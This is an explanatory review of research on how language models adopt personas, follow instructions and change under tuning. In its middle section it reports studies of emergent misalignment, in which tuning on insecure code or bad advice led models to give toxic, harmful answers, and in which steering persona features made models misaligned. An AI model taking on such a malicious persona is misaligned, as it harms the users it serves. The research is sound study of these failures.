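The persona selection model doesn't predict how many examples it takes to change a character. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed an equation that does. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of a persona against everything else are its prior log odds plus the evidence from the prompt. With N independent examples of the persona's answers, that evidence would grow in proportion to N. Earlier work had found that models learn from long prompts more slowly than that, so Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence grow in proportion to N raised to a power below 1.

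Their equation also includes activation steering. To make a steering vector for a persona, they average a model's activations at one layer over prompts that fit the persona, do the same for prompts that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. They then add m times this vector to the activations while the model reads a new prompt. If the model represents the persona along a single direction, and the log odds depend linearly on the position along it, steering adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues therefore interpret it as a change in the prior. Together these assumptions give

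log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log prior odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering, γ is the strength of the evidence and α determines how quickly further examples lose value. The persona becomes more probable than not when the right-hand side passes zero, which happens at

N* = [−(b + a·m)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Take an interest in science as the persona, and suppose that b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log odds are −6 + √N, so even odds come at N = 36. Steering that adds 2 leaves −4 + √N and brings even odds at N = 16. The probability of an answer in keeping with the persona changes as follows:

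| Number of examples | 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Steering adds 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The first example adds 1 to the log odds, and the 36th adds only 0.08. But the probability rises fastest around the 36th example, because a given change in log odds has the largest effect when the probability is near one half. This is how a model can seem to ignore many examples and then change its behaviour quite suddenly. The figures are invented, and Bigelow and colleagues actually chose an interest in science as a case with a relatively high prior. With b = −2, four examples would be enough to bring the probability to one half.

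They tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a tuned model with 8 billion weights. The five main datasets covered personas that the model rarely adopts unprompted: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each dataset has 1,000 statements, and the model must answer yes or no when asked whether it would say each one. "Yes" fits the persona for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so that a general tendency to agree isn't mistaken for the persona. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered as the persona would.

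Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants at some steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five datasets, and the correlation for the crossover points N* was 0.97. These correlations are good evidence that the effects of examples and steering add up on the log-odds scale, but weaker evidence that the equation could predict behaviour for a new persona, because its constants were fitted to data on the same persona. Any family of smooth S-shaped curves would also correlate fairly well with such data.

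The equation has narrower limits too. It allows only two possibilities, the persona and its absence, while a real assistant might become sarcastic, careless or malicious. It fits averages over many questions better than individual answers. It holds only within a range of steering strengths, roughly −3 to 3 for the first three personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The main experiments varied only the examples and the steering, so they did not test the effect of instructions such as "Answer as a keen amateur astronomer", which would presumably add a constant to the log odds, much as steering does.

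### Narrow training and broad change

If training examples are evidence about a character, training on one kind of behaviour should also change others. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an example from Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models on conversations in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the conversation presented the insecure code as educational.

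In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

| Alignment score | Before this training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
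| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The result is clearest for the two GPT models, where training on secure code did no harm. In the Qwen models, both kinds of training also made the answers much less coherent, so some of the fall is probably due to general damage to the models.

Marks and colleagues explain the effect by asking what sort of person would write such code. Someone who plants security flaws unasked is more likely to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so the training gives more weight to Assistants with those traits. If the user asks for insecure code, writing it shows only willingness to follow instructions. A malicious Assistant and a helpful one are then about equally likely to write it, so the training should change the character little, as the result with educational code suggests. Models trained on the harmless habit of using archaic names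 for birds may likewise answer other questions as if they were living in the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states.

It is less obvious why a model doesn't learn that the Assistant is decent but writes bad code. By Bayes' rule, training can't change the odds between two characters that predict the training data equally well, so those odds stay as they were after pretraining. If malicious coders are much more common in the pretraining text than decent people who secretly plant flaws, most of the probability goes to the malicious characters, and the model's behavior changes broadly.

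Evidence from inside the models partly supports this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, to compare activations before and after training. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly. Marks and colleagues point out that the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, which suggests that the model had learned the character before it was trained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues also restored alignment with a few hundred harmless examples. Such a quick recovery is easier to understand if the original Assistant was still available and had only become less probable.

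In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features with similar control in four open-weight models. Steering one feature at a time made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of answers and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. But they also concluded that ordinary human-written text with a relevant meaning is not enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that the structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of a model, also plays an important part. These details should make little difference if only the implied character mattered.

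Costa and Vicente think that training on insecure code may also damage the mechanism that keeps characters distinct. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, compared with 48% after training on secure code. The same character's answers to the same question also became less stable in all four models, though training on secure code produced much of the same change. Yet GPT-4o correctly followed a simple instruction to look up a number in a table in all 300 trials, so its ability to carry out an instruction apparently survived a large change in the character.

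The new character isn't always consistent either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of harmful data and asked each copy whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fitted it better. Copies trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned one every time. Yet when the researchers kept only the worst of ten answers to each question, 65%, 97% and 92% of the answers kept from these three models, respectively, were harmful. In each model, the activation directions for harmful behaviour and self-description were also nearly independent, although they should be related if a single malicious character produced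 both.

### Whether "character" explains anything

One could object that "character" merely redescribes the behaviour in these results. An Assistant that writes insecure code can be called malicious if it also insults people, or careless if it is polite. Either answer in the last experiment fits some persona, since a malicious Assistant might admit to being misaligned and a deceitful one would deny it. Weckauff and colleagues note that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be.

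The theory is harder to test because it allows for a range of Assistants, for poor imitations of the Assistant and for lapses out of character. When Claude Haiku 4.5 called 3 + 5 = 8 incorrect and then correct, Marks and colleagues guessed that the model was trying to combine two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one who says "no" to trick questions and one who knows arithmetic. That may be right, but few observations could count against a theory that freely permits such explanations.

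Defenders can reply that the account predicts where behaviour will switch. The equation of Bigelow and colleagues predicts how many examples are needed to switch it, such as 16 after a certain amount of steering and 36 without it. Merely calling an assistant scientific doesn't provide these numbers. The equation's predictions were accurate at steering strengths left out of the fit, which answers the charge that the theory predicts nothing. But this doesn't show that the thing inferred is a character, because the equation worked similarly on a task that involves no personality, in which the model had to label financial sentences with the words "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped around.

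The persona account differs from the others in its claim that a trait links behaviours with no task in common, as with the bird names and the 38 states. So far the evidence for such links is mostly qualitative, and Marks and colleagues explained the best-known cases after others had found them. A stricter test would be to estimate the prior and the strength of evidence from one kind of question, such as whether the assistant enjoys science, and then predict how many examples it would take to change the assistant's choice of books or holidays.

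## Instructions as text that must be continued without contradiction

*Pelican Soup Framework* (Chiang and Yogatama, 2026) bases its theory of instruction following on the fact that writers don't usually contradict what they have already written, such as by having a visitor walk through a door they just described as locked. In this account, an instruction rules out some continuations, as any earlier sentence does. The theory is meant to explain how models follow instructions they have never seen. The theory of Xie and colleagues doesn't cover these cases because it requires the task to be one of the concepts behind the pretraining text.

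### The riddle and the assumptions

Pelican soup is a riddle game in which one player describes a strange event and the others try to discover why it happened by asking yes/no questions. For example, a man orders pelican soup in a restaurant, takes a sip and loses his mind. The players learn that the soup was neither badly cooked nor toxic, that it reminded him of something, and that someone who had once cooked pelican soup for him is now dead. Each reply rules out the stories that contradict it, and players who have found the right story can answer any further question about it. Chiang and Yogatama compare the hidden story to a task and the answered questions to the examples in a few-shot prompt. They suggest that players succeed because they share the storyteller's common sense about how events fit together.

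The theory makes four assumptions about text:

1. For any two sentences, people can tell whether they contradict each other, whether one entails the other, or whether they are neutral.
2. A paragraph that contains two contradictory sentences has probability zero.
3. Some words take on a meaning within a document and keep it throughout. If "she" stands for a person who owns a house, "she has no property" can't occur.
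4. A document is a series of paragraphs that use such words, with a delimiter such as a blank line between them.

A model is "perfect", in their definition, if everything it writes satisfies these assumptions.

### Why a perfect model complies

Let u be an instruction, x an input and Y the set of acceptable answers. The instruction describes the task if, for every possible answer y,

y is in Y exactly when u, x and y together are free of contradiction

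The main result then follows directly, because a perfect model continues the prompt only with text that doesn't contradict it, and any such text is an acceptable answer by this definition. Chiang and Yogatama call the conclusion trivial.

In sentiment classification, the instruction might define "positive" as "I like the movie" and "negative" as "I dislike the movie". An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding In-Context Learning with a Pelican Soup Framework* (2024), uses the input "I would recommend this movie". Answering "negative" would amount to adding "I dislike the movie", which contradicts the review given the common-sense rule that people recommend only what they like. A perfect model therefore never answers "negative", while "positive" causes no contradiction.

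The earlier version had a stricter definition, in which the input must entail the meaning of the right label. The review "The film is two hours long" neither entails nor contradicts either label's meaning, so both labels fit the 2026 definition and neither fits the earlier one.

The proof also has a gap that Chiang and Yogatama don't mention. The second assumption forbids contradictions between two sentences, but the definition of a task concerns u, x and y together. Suppose the instruction is "If the review recommends the film, the label is positive", the review does recommend it, and the model answers "The label is negative". Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three. As written, the assumptions allow this wrong answer. Requiring each paragraph to be consistent as a whole would close the gap.

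### The bound for prompts with examples

For a prompt with T examples, let r_t be the correct label for the input x_t, d the delimiter and S_{t−1} the examples before x_t. The average log probability of the correct labels satisfies

(1/T) Σ log Pr(r_t | x_t, S_{t−1}) ≥ (1/T) log Pr(z*) + A + B

A = (1/T) Σ log Pr(r_t, d | x_t, z*, S_{t−1})

B = (1/T) Σ log [Pr(x_t | z*, S_{t−1}) / Pr(x_t | S_{t−1})]

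Here z* is the association between the labels and their meanings in the task. If a prompt marks favourable reviews "foo" and hostile ones "bar", z* pairs "foo" with "I like the movie" and "bar" with "I dislike the movie". The proof adapts Zhang and colleagues' analysis, replacing the hidden concept with z*. B is zero or positive on average when the inputs resemble text that z* would produce, so it can be dropped. If A is also zero, the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

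The bound is lower when the labels are odd, but the gap narrows with more examples. Suppose z* has a prior of 0.1 when the labels are natural, and one in a million when "positive" marks the bad films. Over ten examples, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct labels is then at least 0.79 with the natural labels and 0.25 with the odd ones. Over a hundred examples, these lower bounds rise to 0.98 and 0.87.

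However, A is zero only when a constraint on the output forces the model to write a label, a condition that Chiang and Yogatama give in an appendix but omit from the main text of the 2026 paper. They argue in the main text that consistency gives every wrong label a probability of zero. The right label still isn't certain, because the model can continue a film review with another sentence of the review. If an unconstrained model gives the right label and delimiter a probability of 0.6 each time, A stays at log 0.6, or −0.51, however many examples the prompt contains.

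The 2024 version addressed this explicitly by adding a variable for a genre of documents in which a label always follows the input, and replacing Pr(z*) with the joint probability of z* and that genre. Such documents are rare, which makes the unconstrained task harder. On this account, instruction tuning helps by making them more common. If tuning raised the genre's probability from one in ten thousand to one half, the limit on the total shortfall would fall by about 8.5. This reduction matters most when the prompt has few examples.

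### Unseen instructions as new combinations

Language can express endlessly many tasks, and no training set covers them all. To address this, Chiang and Yogatama also assume that there is a finite set of atomic concepts, a set of rules that connect them (such as "if something moved, its position changed"), and a way to translate every sentence into a logical formula built from those concepts. Two formulas must contradict or entail each other under the rules exactly when people would judge that the corresponding sentences do. This assumption is partly inspired by the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea of a language of thought.

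A finite program for manipulating formulas could then handle an unlimited number of tasks. A network that had learned such a program in pretraining could follow a new request, such as summarising a lease as a limerick, because "lease", "summary" and "limerick" are already familiar. The theory doesn't settle whether next-token training ever produces such a program.

### Calcutec and other experiments

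Chiang and Yogatama built an artificial language, Calcutec, with 100 symbols as atomic concepts and five rules for deriving each symbol from two others. Each document contains 16 paragraphs, and each paragraph is a logical proof with some steps missing. Four other symbols act like pronouns, and each one used in a document stands for either of two concepts within that document. They generated 60,000 documents, kept 10,000 for validation and trained a six-layer transformer on the rest.

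In the tests, the network had to decide which of two classes followed from a set of symbols, so random guessing would score 50%. Each class had a pronoun-like symbol as its label. Some prompts showed only inputs and labels, while others also showed the steps of the proof.

| Concepts that define each class | Four examples, labels only | Four examples with proof steps |
|---|---|---|
| One | 57.1% | 91.7% |
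| Two | 53.5% | 76.3% |
| Three | 53.0% | 73.0% |

Accuracy was similar for combinations of concepts that never shared a symbol in training, and rare symbols worked about as well as common ones when used as labels. With labels only, accuracy rose with the number of examples roughly as the bound predicts, but it was barely above chance at four examples. Prompts with proof steps look more like the training documents, which probably explains much of their advantage. They still needed enough examples, since accuracy in the simplest task was 49% with two and about 90% with four.

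Because Calcutec prompts contain no instructions, Chiang and Yogatama studied instructions using arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 15, with an unfinished equation as the instruction. Every training problem drew its five numbers either from 0 to 9 or from 6 to 15. The unseen problems mixed numbers from 0 to 5 with numbers from 10 to 15. Networks trained on worked steps solved 97.5% of problems like those in training and 75.3% of the mixed ones. Networks trained only on final results solved 99.3% and 49.7%. Learning how the parts of a problem relate evidently helps with new combinations. But in this language an answer always follows the equals sign, so a network could not continue a problem by writing another one instead of answering it.

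The only test on natural text used GPT2-Large, a small model by current standards, with 16 examples per prompt. If models learn in context by attaching meanings to words, pronouns should make good labels, because their meaning changes often in ordinary text. Prompts that used "he" and "she" as labels, in the form "[review]", he thought, averaged 61.8% over four classification datasets, against 58.7% for prompts written for each task and 53.7% for the same prompts with "foo" and "bar" as labels. The pronoun prompts also had different wording, which may explain part of the difference. Chiang and Yogatama describe the result as a correlation that needs further study.

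### Contradictions in real text

Taken literally, the consistency assumption is false. A novelist can have one character say a door is locked and another deny it in the same paragraph. Factual writing also contains contradictions. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates, from a sample of 700 facts, that at least 3.3% of facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in the encyclopedia. That figure includes conflicts between articles, which don't violate the assumption, so the rate within paragraphs is presumably much lower. Still, *WikiContradict* (2024) draws on about 1,200 articles that editors had tagged for contradictions, and some of those contradictions are within a single article. Pretraining datasets usually include the text of such articles without the tags.

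Chiang and Yogatama acknowledge that they leave out such noise. A weaker theory could allow for it by assuming contradictions are improbable rather than impossible. A good model would then give wrong answers a small probability instead of zero.

Research on real models gives that weaker theory some support. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that an ideal model's probabilities can be used to determine which sentences entail which, if writers are truthful and never tell readers what they already know. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the method on models such as Llama 2. The probabilities separated entailed sentences from others better than chance, so next-token training seems to teach models something about logical relations.

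In most of the datasets, though, the effect was the opposite of what the theory predicts. After "I have two cats", the theory predicts that "I have a cat" is unlikely because it is redundant, but the models generally assigned entailed sentences a higher probability than others. Real writers repeat themselves more than the proof assumes. Merrill and colleagues found that the preceding five sentences entailed 0.24% of sentences in a Wikipedia sample and 1.88% in a news sample, compared with at most a few in 100,000 for the proof's ideal writers. Other predictions proved for perfect models can fail in the same way if the proofs make wrong assumptions about writers.

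### Consistent text that ignores the instruction

A more basic objection, which Chiang and Yogatama don't discuss, is that text can be consistent with an instruction without carrying it out. In OpenAI's moon-landing example, GPT-3 responded to a request with a list of more requests. None of them contradicts the original request, so a perfect model could write the same list.

Suppose that, in web text, a request for a translation is followed by another exercise 70% of the time, unrelated text 9% of the time, a correct translation 20% of the time and a wrong one 1% of the time. Removing contradictions eliminates only the wrong translations, which raises the probability of a correct one from 20% to 20.2%.

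Defenders could reply that the list of requests does violate the instruction, because by their definition an instruction describes a task only if every consistent continuation is an acceptable answer. "Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old" would then be short for "The next passage explains the moon landing to a six-year-old", which the list makes false. The theorem would then hold, but the reply assumes what needs explaining, because base models often treat a request as just one item in a list.

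By the formal definition of a perfect model, one that answered every prompt with "Grass is green" would come close, since few prompts contradict that sentence. In discussing the limits of their work, Chiang and Yogatama instead describe a perfect model as one that captures the distribution of natural language exactly. Such a model would answer requests only as often as they are answered on web pages. They also state that it is unverified whether real, imperfect models have the abilities they prove for perfect ones. The training data may not cover every test case, and models may not generalise perfectly from it. They consider analysing how networks generalise to be outside the paper's scope.

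The genre variable from the 2024 version would supply much of what is missing if we extended it from labelled examples to requests in general. Suppose that, in the translation example, tuning cut the share of further exercises and unrelated text from 79% to 1% and left correct translations 20 times as common as wrong ones. A correct translation would then have a probability of about 94%, and ruling out contradictions would raise that to 99%.

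## Instruction tuning as access to an ability already learned

If a base model already gives some probability to the right answer, further training may only have to make the competing continuations less likely. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) extended this idea to post-training in general and called it the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which formats to use with users. A base model can already continue a textbook, an exam paper or a forum thread about photosynthesis, so on this view it only has to learn that a user who asks about it wants an explanation in the style of a helpful assistant.

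### A thousand examples and a few changed words

If tuning mostly teaches a style, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, and the researchers wrote most of the others. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated the tuned model's answer equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4. The researchers also checked 50 answers by hand, and 44 met the prompt's requirements.

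In tests with a smaller model, training on 16 times as many examples from Stack Exchange left the quality of the answers about the same, whereas better and more varied examples improved it. Adding only 30 conversations to the original 1,000 examples cut the large model's failures in dialogue from 15 of 42 replies to 1 of 46. Thirty examples seem too few to teach a model to converse, so it had probably learned most of the skill already. However, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often lead to a weak answer.

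Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, studied how tuning changes a model's choice of individual tokens. They had a tuned Llama 2 model answer 1,000 prompts, and at each position they checked how its base model ranked the chosen token after the same text. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that tuning made much more likely were largely stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and words used in refusals, while words that carried facts were usually the base model's first choice too.

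These figures overstate how similar the two models are, because at each token the base model had read the tuned model's answer up to that point. On its own, it might have begun with another question and never reached the facts. The remaining 22.3% also amounts to about 45 tokens in a 200-token answer. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess, where a weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, yet working out which of its other moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

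Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same behaviour from base models without tuning. Their prompt, URIAL, uses about 1,000 tokens to describe a helpful assistant and give three example answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and safety. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the tuned version. The base version of Llama-2-70B also scored higher than the tuned one, at 4.74 compared with 4.67, but for the weaker Llama-2-7B the tuned version scored higher, at 4.47 compared with 4.33. They accept that coding, mathematics and work as an interactive agent may still need tuning.

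### Tuning without instructions, or on one task

Both LIMA and URIAL show the model a range of requests with good answers. Hewitt and colleagues first trained models without the requests, then without the range. In the first method, response tuning, they replaced every instruction in the LIMA data with an empty string, so that training raised P(response) instead of P(response | instruction). The model might see a recipe for tiramisu without the request that prompted it. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt writes that he expected this to produce a nonsense model.

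Single-task tuning kept the instructions, but each dataset had only one kind. One dataset contained 571 poems, each after a prompt of the form "Write a poem called X". The others contained school mathematics problems, recipes, short Python programs and chess games.

They compared each model with the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA. A language model judged which of the two gave the better answer to general requests, with a correction for answer length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two models were equally good.

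| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B: wins against ordinary tuning | OLMo-7B: wins against ordinary tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes only | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Python programs only | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Response tuning came surprisingly close to ordinary tuning, and removing possible clues to the link between request and answer made little difference. Fewer than 10% of the LIMA responses begin by restating the question, and when Hewitt and colleagues rewrote those, the win rate for OLMo was almost unchanged at 43.3%. Replacing the labels "user" and "assistant" in the prompt with the letters A and B lowered the win rate for Llama 2 only to 41.8%. Chatterjee and colleagues made the opposite change, training on instructions alone,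 and this often improved their models too. Apparently a model can learn much of the connection between requests and answers in pretraining.

Hewitt and colleagues tested this by asking whether a model assigns a higher probability to the right response to an instruction than to a good response to a different instruction. Tuning didn't improve this ranking. The Llama 2 base model ranked the right response higher for 80.4% of pairs, and the tuned version did so for 77.4%. For OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The test is fairly easy, because a response can be likely just because it matches the instruction's topic, as a tiramisu recipe would be after almost any text about tiramisu.

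An example shows why a good ranking might be enough. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model writes another request 99% of the time, a recipe 1% of the time and tax advice one time in a million. Response tuning on other subjects might multiply the odds of any assistant-like reply by 10,000. The probability of a recipe would then be about 99%, and the probability of tax advice would be only about 0.01%. This would happen even though the training never linked recipes to requests for them.

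Single-task tuning is harder to explain in this way, because poems are bad responses to most requests. But the model tuned on poems usually answered other requests in ordinary prose. The model tuned on mathematics also wrote fairly normal answers, but ended them with four hash marks and a whole number, as in its training data. It followed the style of that data closely only when the request resembled a school mathematics problem. So narrow training had a broad effect, as it did with insecure code, but here the effect was to make the models answer requests.

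The exception is the model tuned on chess, which answered almost every request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because chess games begin in only a few ways, so the opening moves are very easy to learn. The prompts may also have mattered, because a title followed by a poem is an example of a request being fulfilled, whereas the chess prompts only listed two players' ratings.

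### Three rules and a base model

If so many kinds of training have this effect, the required change may be simple. Hewitt and colleagues tested that idea by writing the change by hand, with no training at all. Their rules give every token w a score r(w), which can depend on the response so far, and they convert the scores into a probability distribution in which p_rules(w) is proportional to exp(r(w)). They then multiply it by the base model's distribution:

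p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here x is the text so far, and Z(x) is the sum of the products over all tokens, which makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a reply to "How do I make tiramisu?" has only three possible first tokens. The left angle bracket would begin a formatting tag, "I" would begin "I don't know", and "Whisk" would begin a recipe. The base probabilities below are invented, but the scores come from the actual rules.

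| Token | Base probability | Score | Rule probability | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left angle bracket | 0.80 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.0143 | 0.22 |
| "I" | 0.15 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.0010 | 0.02 |
| "Whisk" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.976 | 0.0488 | 0.76 |

The products sum to Z = 0.0641, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. A token needs a reasonable probability under both distributions to end up with a high one. The rules contain nothing about cooking and would score "Whisk" and "Elephant" equally, so only the base model can make "Whisk" the more probable of the two. If the base model gave "Whisk" a probability of 0.0001, the formatting tag would still have the highest final probability.

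The three rules are as follows:

1. The token that ends the response gets a score of 15 × (length of the response)/250. After 50 tokens the score is 3, which multiplies its odds by about 20, and after 100 tokens it is 6, which multiplies them by about 400.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score at every position. Those that begin formatting tags get −4, "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, while the exclamation mark and several characters used to lay out lists and headings get +1.
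3. Every token that has already appeared in the response gets −1.5, which reduces its odds to about 22% of what they were.

In the blog post, Hewitt gives a reason for each rule. Base models tend not to stop, they often repeat the prompt's formatting or write phrases such as "I don't know", and they often follow a good first sentence with variations on it. With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons against ordinary tuning, slightly more than with the best single-task tuning. Removing the first rule lowered this to 10.4%, removing the second to 16.3%, and removing the third to 14.3%.

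A win rate of 24.4% is far below 50%, and Hewitt and colleagues describe only one of their three sample answers as really good. They also adjusted the rules by hand on a separate set of test instructions, so the rules partly reflect human searching. Hewitt doubts that tuned models learn these particular rules. But the experiment shows that a change containing no information about the content of any request can make a base model often carry out requests.

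### The length of the shortest program

"Capabilities" and "formats" have no exact meaning in the original hypothesis, which makes it difficult to say what would refute it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these terms with a quantity of information. They define a task T as a set of inputs, each with a probability, and a rule for scoring answers. For school mathematics, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches this score on average:

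C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program can also use a model with weights θ, the complexity becomes

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

The information a pretrained model contains about a task is the difference between the number of bits a program needs to perform the task on its own and the number it needs with the model's help. The hypothesis is that, for many tasks of practical interest, the first number is large and the second is small. Suppose a program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would need ten billion bits on its own, but only 5,000 with the help of a base model. The model would then contain almost all the information needed.

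No general procedure can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote programs of many lengths and recorded the score of each. Each program's length is an upper bound on the complexity of reaching its score. The length includes the Python script and any data or weights it loads, but not the base model or standard software libraries. Some programs contain a prompt with a few examples. Others contain training examples and tune the model on them before answering. The longest contain changes to the weights, or a whole new set of weights.

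The programs use the model itself to compress the text they store. A passage to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so 100 tokens with a probability of one quarter each take 200 bits. An example that the model was already likely to generate therefore takes very few bits.

Very short programs had large effects on pretrained models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The shortest programs usually work by prompting, and the script that supplies the prompt takes 3,704 bits, so the compressed prompt itself probably took only about 650. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the BLEU score of Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable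 rules such as "use only lowercase", all three models needed slightly more than 10⁷ bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The best mathematics score they could get from Olmo3-7B was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining, but the higher score took a program of 5 × 10⁶ bits (0.6 megabytes). The best IFEval score took 2.5 × 10⁷ bits (3.1 megabytes). For SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, the mathematics score stopped rising only at 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (about 6.2 gigabytes). After post-training, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits made hardly any difference. The paper's conclusion gives this length as less than a kilobyte, although 10⁴ bits is 1.25 kilobytes.

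We would expect this fall in length if post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach, but its size is uncertain. The 6.2 gigabytes are about 16 bits for each of SmolLM3's weights, so the program apparently stored a complete tuned model. Those weights came from training on a dataset that Vergara-Browne and colleagues put at about 3 × 10⁷ bits. In principle, a program of about four megabytes could store the data, repeat the training and reach the same score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also note that post-training included examples made for both GSM8K and IFEval, which may account for part of the fall. Between the two checkpoints, SmolLM3 was also trained on 3.2 trillion tokens in an intermediate stage, far more than the 37.5 billion in post-training proper.

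A small amount of information can also give a model a new ability. The rules of a newly invented card game might take 1,000 bits. A base model that could play after reading them would be highly adaptable by this definition, although it had never known the game. The definition measures how much a program must add to the model, and it doesn't distinguish between adding a format, a fact or a method.

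### Knowing where the key is

Another way to separate ability from access is to test the same knowledge with and without a question. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) did this in *Entity tracking in sub-billion parameter language models emerges and exceeds human performance*, using short stories in which people move objects around a room. In one, Mia moves a key from a drawer to a bag. In the explicit test, the model must name the key's location in a single word. The implicit test compares the probabilities the model assigns to two continuations. Mia later takes the key out of the bag in one and out of a box in the other. A model that gives the first a higher probability has kept track of the key, even if it can't answer questions about it.

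Instruction tuning raised the accuracy of OLMo 2 models on the explicit test by up to 52.4 percentage points. It did not improve accuracy on the implicit test, where the smallest model, with one billion weights, fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. That model was already doing well before tuning, since people scored 79.3% on a similar choice under time pressure. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that tuning makes the ability easier to express as an answer but does not deepen it.

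The result fits the hypothesis well, with two reservations. A model that scores 88.5% has little room to improve, so the implicit test might not detect a modest gain in ability. The explicit prompt also forbids explanations, introductory phrases and punctuation, and gives no worked examples, so part of the 52.4 points may come from tuned models' greater familiarity with such rules. Tuning also doesn't always give full access to the ability, since the tuned model with 13 billion weights answered only 65.6% of the explicit questions correctly.

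### What post-training may add

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) interpreted the hypothesis as predicting that a few examples would quickly bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that the paper instead found that scores on many tasks keep improving with considerably more tuning. This is compatible with the plateau in LIMA, which concerned the general helpfulness of answers and not accuracy on particular tasks, but it suggests that such a plateau is not typical.

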